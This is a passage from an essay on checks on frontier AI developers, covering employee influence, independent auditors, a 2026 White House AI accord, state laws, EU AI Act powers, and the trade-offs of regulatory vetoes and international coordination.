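Staff can also push a company towards caution. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes their influence to the shortage of top researchers, some of whom have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state legislators, but the company said its positions were driven by what it saw in its own technology. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in protest, some employees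 at the leading companies urged executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

This influence has limits. OpenAI fired three employees on October 1 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders don't know what the employees did, so they can't tell whether the company was protecting secrets or discouraging dissent. That is a good reason to have an independent body that employees can approach safely. Researchers, like executives, are unelected, and many own shares. They are well placed to warn of a danger, but that doesn't entitle them to decide what risks everyone else should accept.

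Outside evaluators and auditors can discover what a board or the public would miss, but the value of their work depends on who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The same arrangement could work for AI, although few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

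Under the White House accord of September 29, 2026, companies choose their own auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees both. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

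The accord now has some deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet these deadlines, but a company that misses them faces no penalty under the accord. Nothing published by early October gave the president's new AI task force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

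State laws are compulsory but mostly concern information. California requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating auditors. California's fines reach $1 million per violation, which a model earning $100 million a week would make in less than two hours. Public embarrassment and private lawsuits may deter a large company more than the fines do.

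The EU has the strongest power to stop a release. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before a launch, so the Commission might not act until people are already using the model.

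Giving another body a veto prevents some unsafe releases but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose a company and a regulator each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe models and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, the chance of releasing an unsafe model falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of blocking a safe one rises from 10% to 19%. A veto is therefore most useful for irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a pathogen. For an ordinary update that the company can withdraw in minutes, reporting and audits are probably enough.

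### Rules that bind every competitor

A careful developer that spends eight weeks on extra tests may lose customers to rivals. A law that requires every developer to do the same tests removes this disadvantage, because they all launch later. The law doesn't have to cover every company in the world to have most of this effect, provided that those outside it are well over eight weeks behind.

The EU comes closest to this among the existing checks, because American and Chinese developers must follow the same rules if they offer their models there. In October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require strong internal risk management and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation. His administration has also proposed overriding state AI laws, as AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) records.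 If Congress accepted that proposal without passing a strong federal law, American developers would lose the few duties they share.

One objection to giving governments the final say is that companies may control the rules. An early draft of Trump's June order proposed 90 days of early access to new models. According to a consultant quoted by PPC Land, Trump put off signing it after the industry and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, pushed back. The signed version shortened the period to 30 days.

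Governments may also use the power for their own purposes. The American government already keeps some software flaws secret, and the order gives it early access to models that could help it find more. A regulator would be easier to trust if it were separate from the intelligence agencies, published its reasons and had to defend its decisions in court.

Slow legislation is also a serious problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was still OpenAI's best language model, and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. Legislators can partly solve this by setting the acceptable level of risk in law and letting a specialist agency update the tests. Developers would still need the authority to shut down a model themselves, because they can act long before an agency has read the first report.

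Foreign developers are the hardest to regulate. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national laws, the unilateralist's curse applies to nations instead, and the most optimistic government decides for the rest. If three governments each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27%. With five companies it would be 41%, so leaving the decision to governments lowers the risk if they judge at least as well as the companies. The EU can keep a foreign company from selling a model in Europe, but it can't remove weights that people have already downloaded. Countries would need an international agreement on such models before their release, and defences for when it fails.
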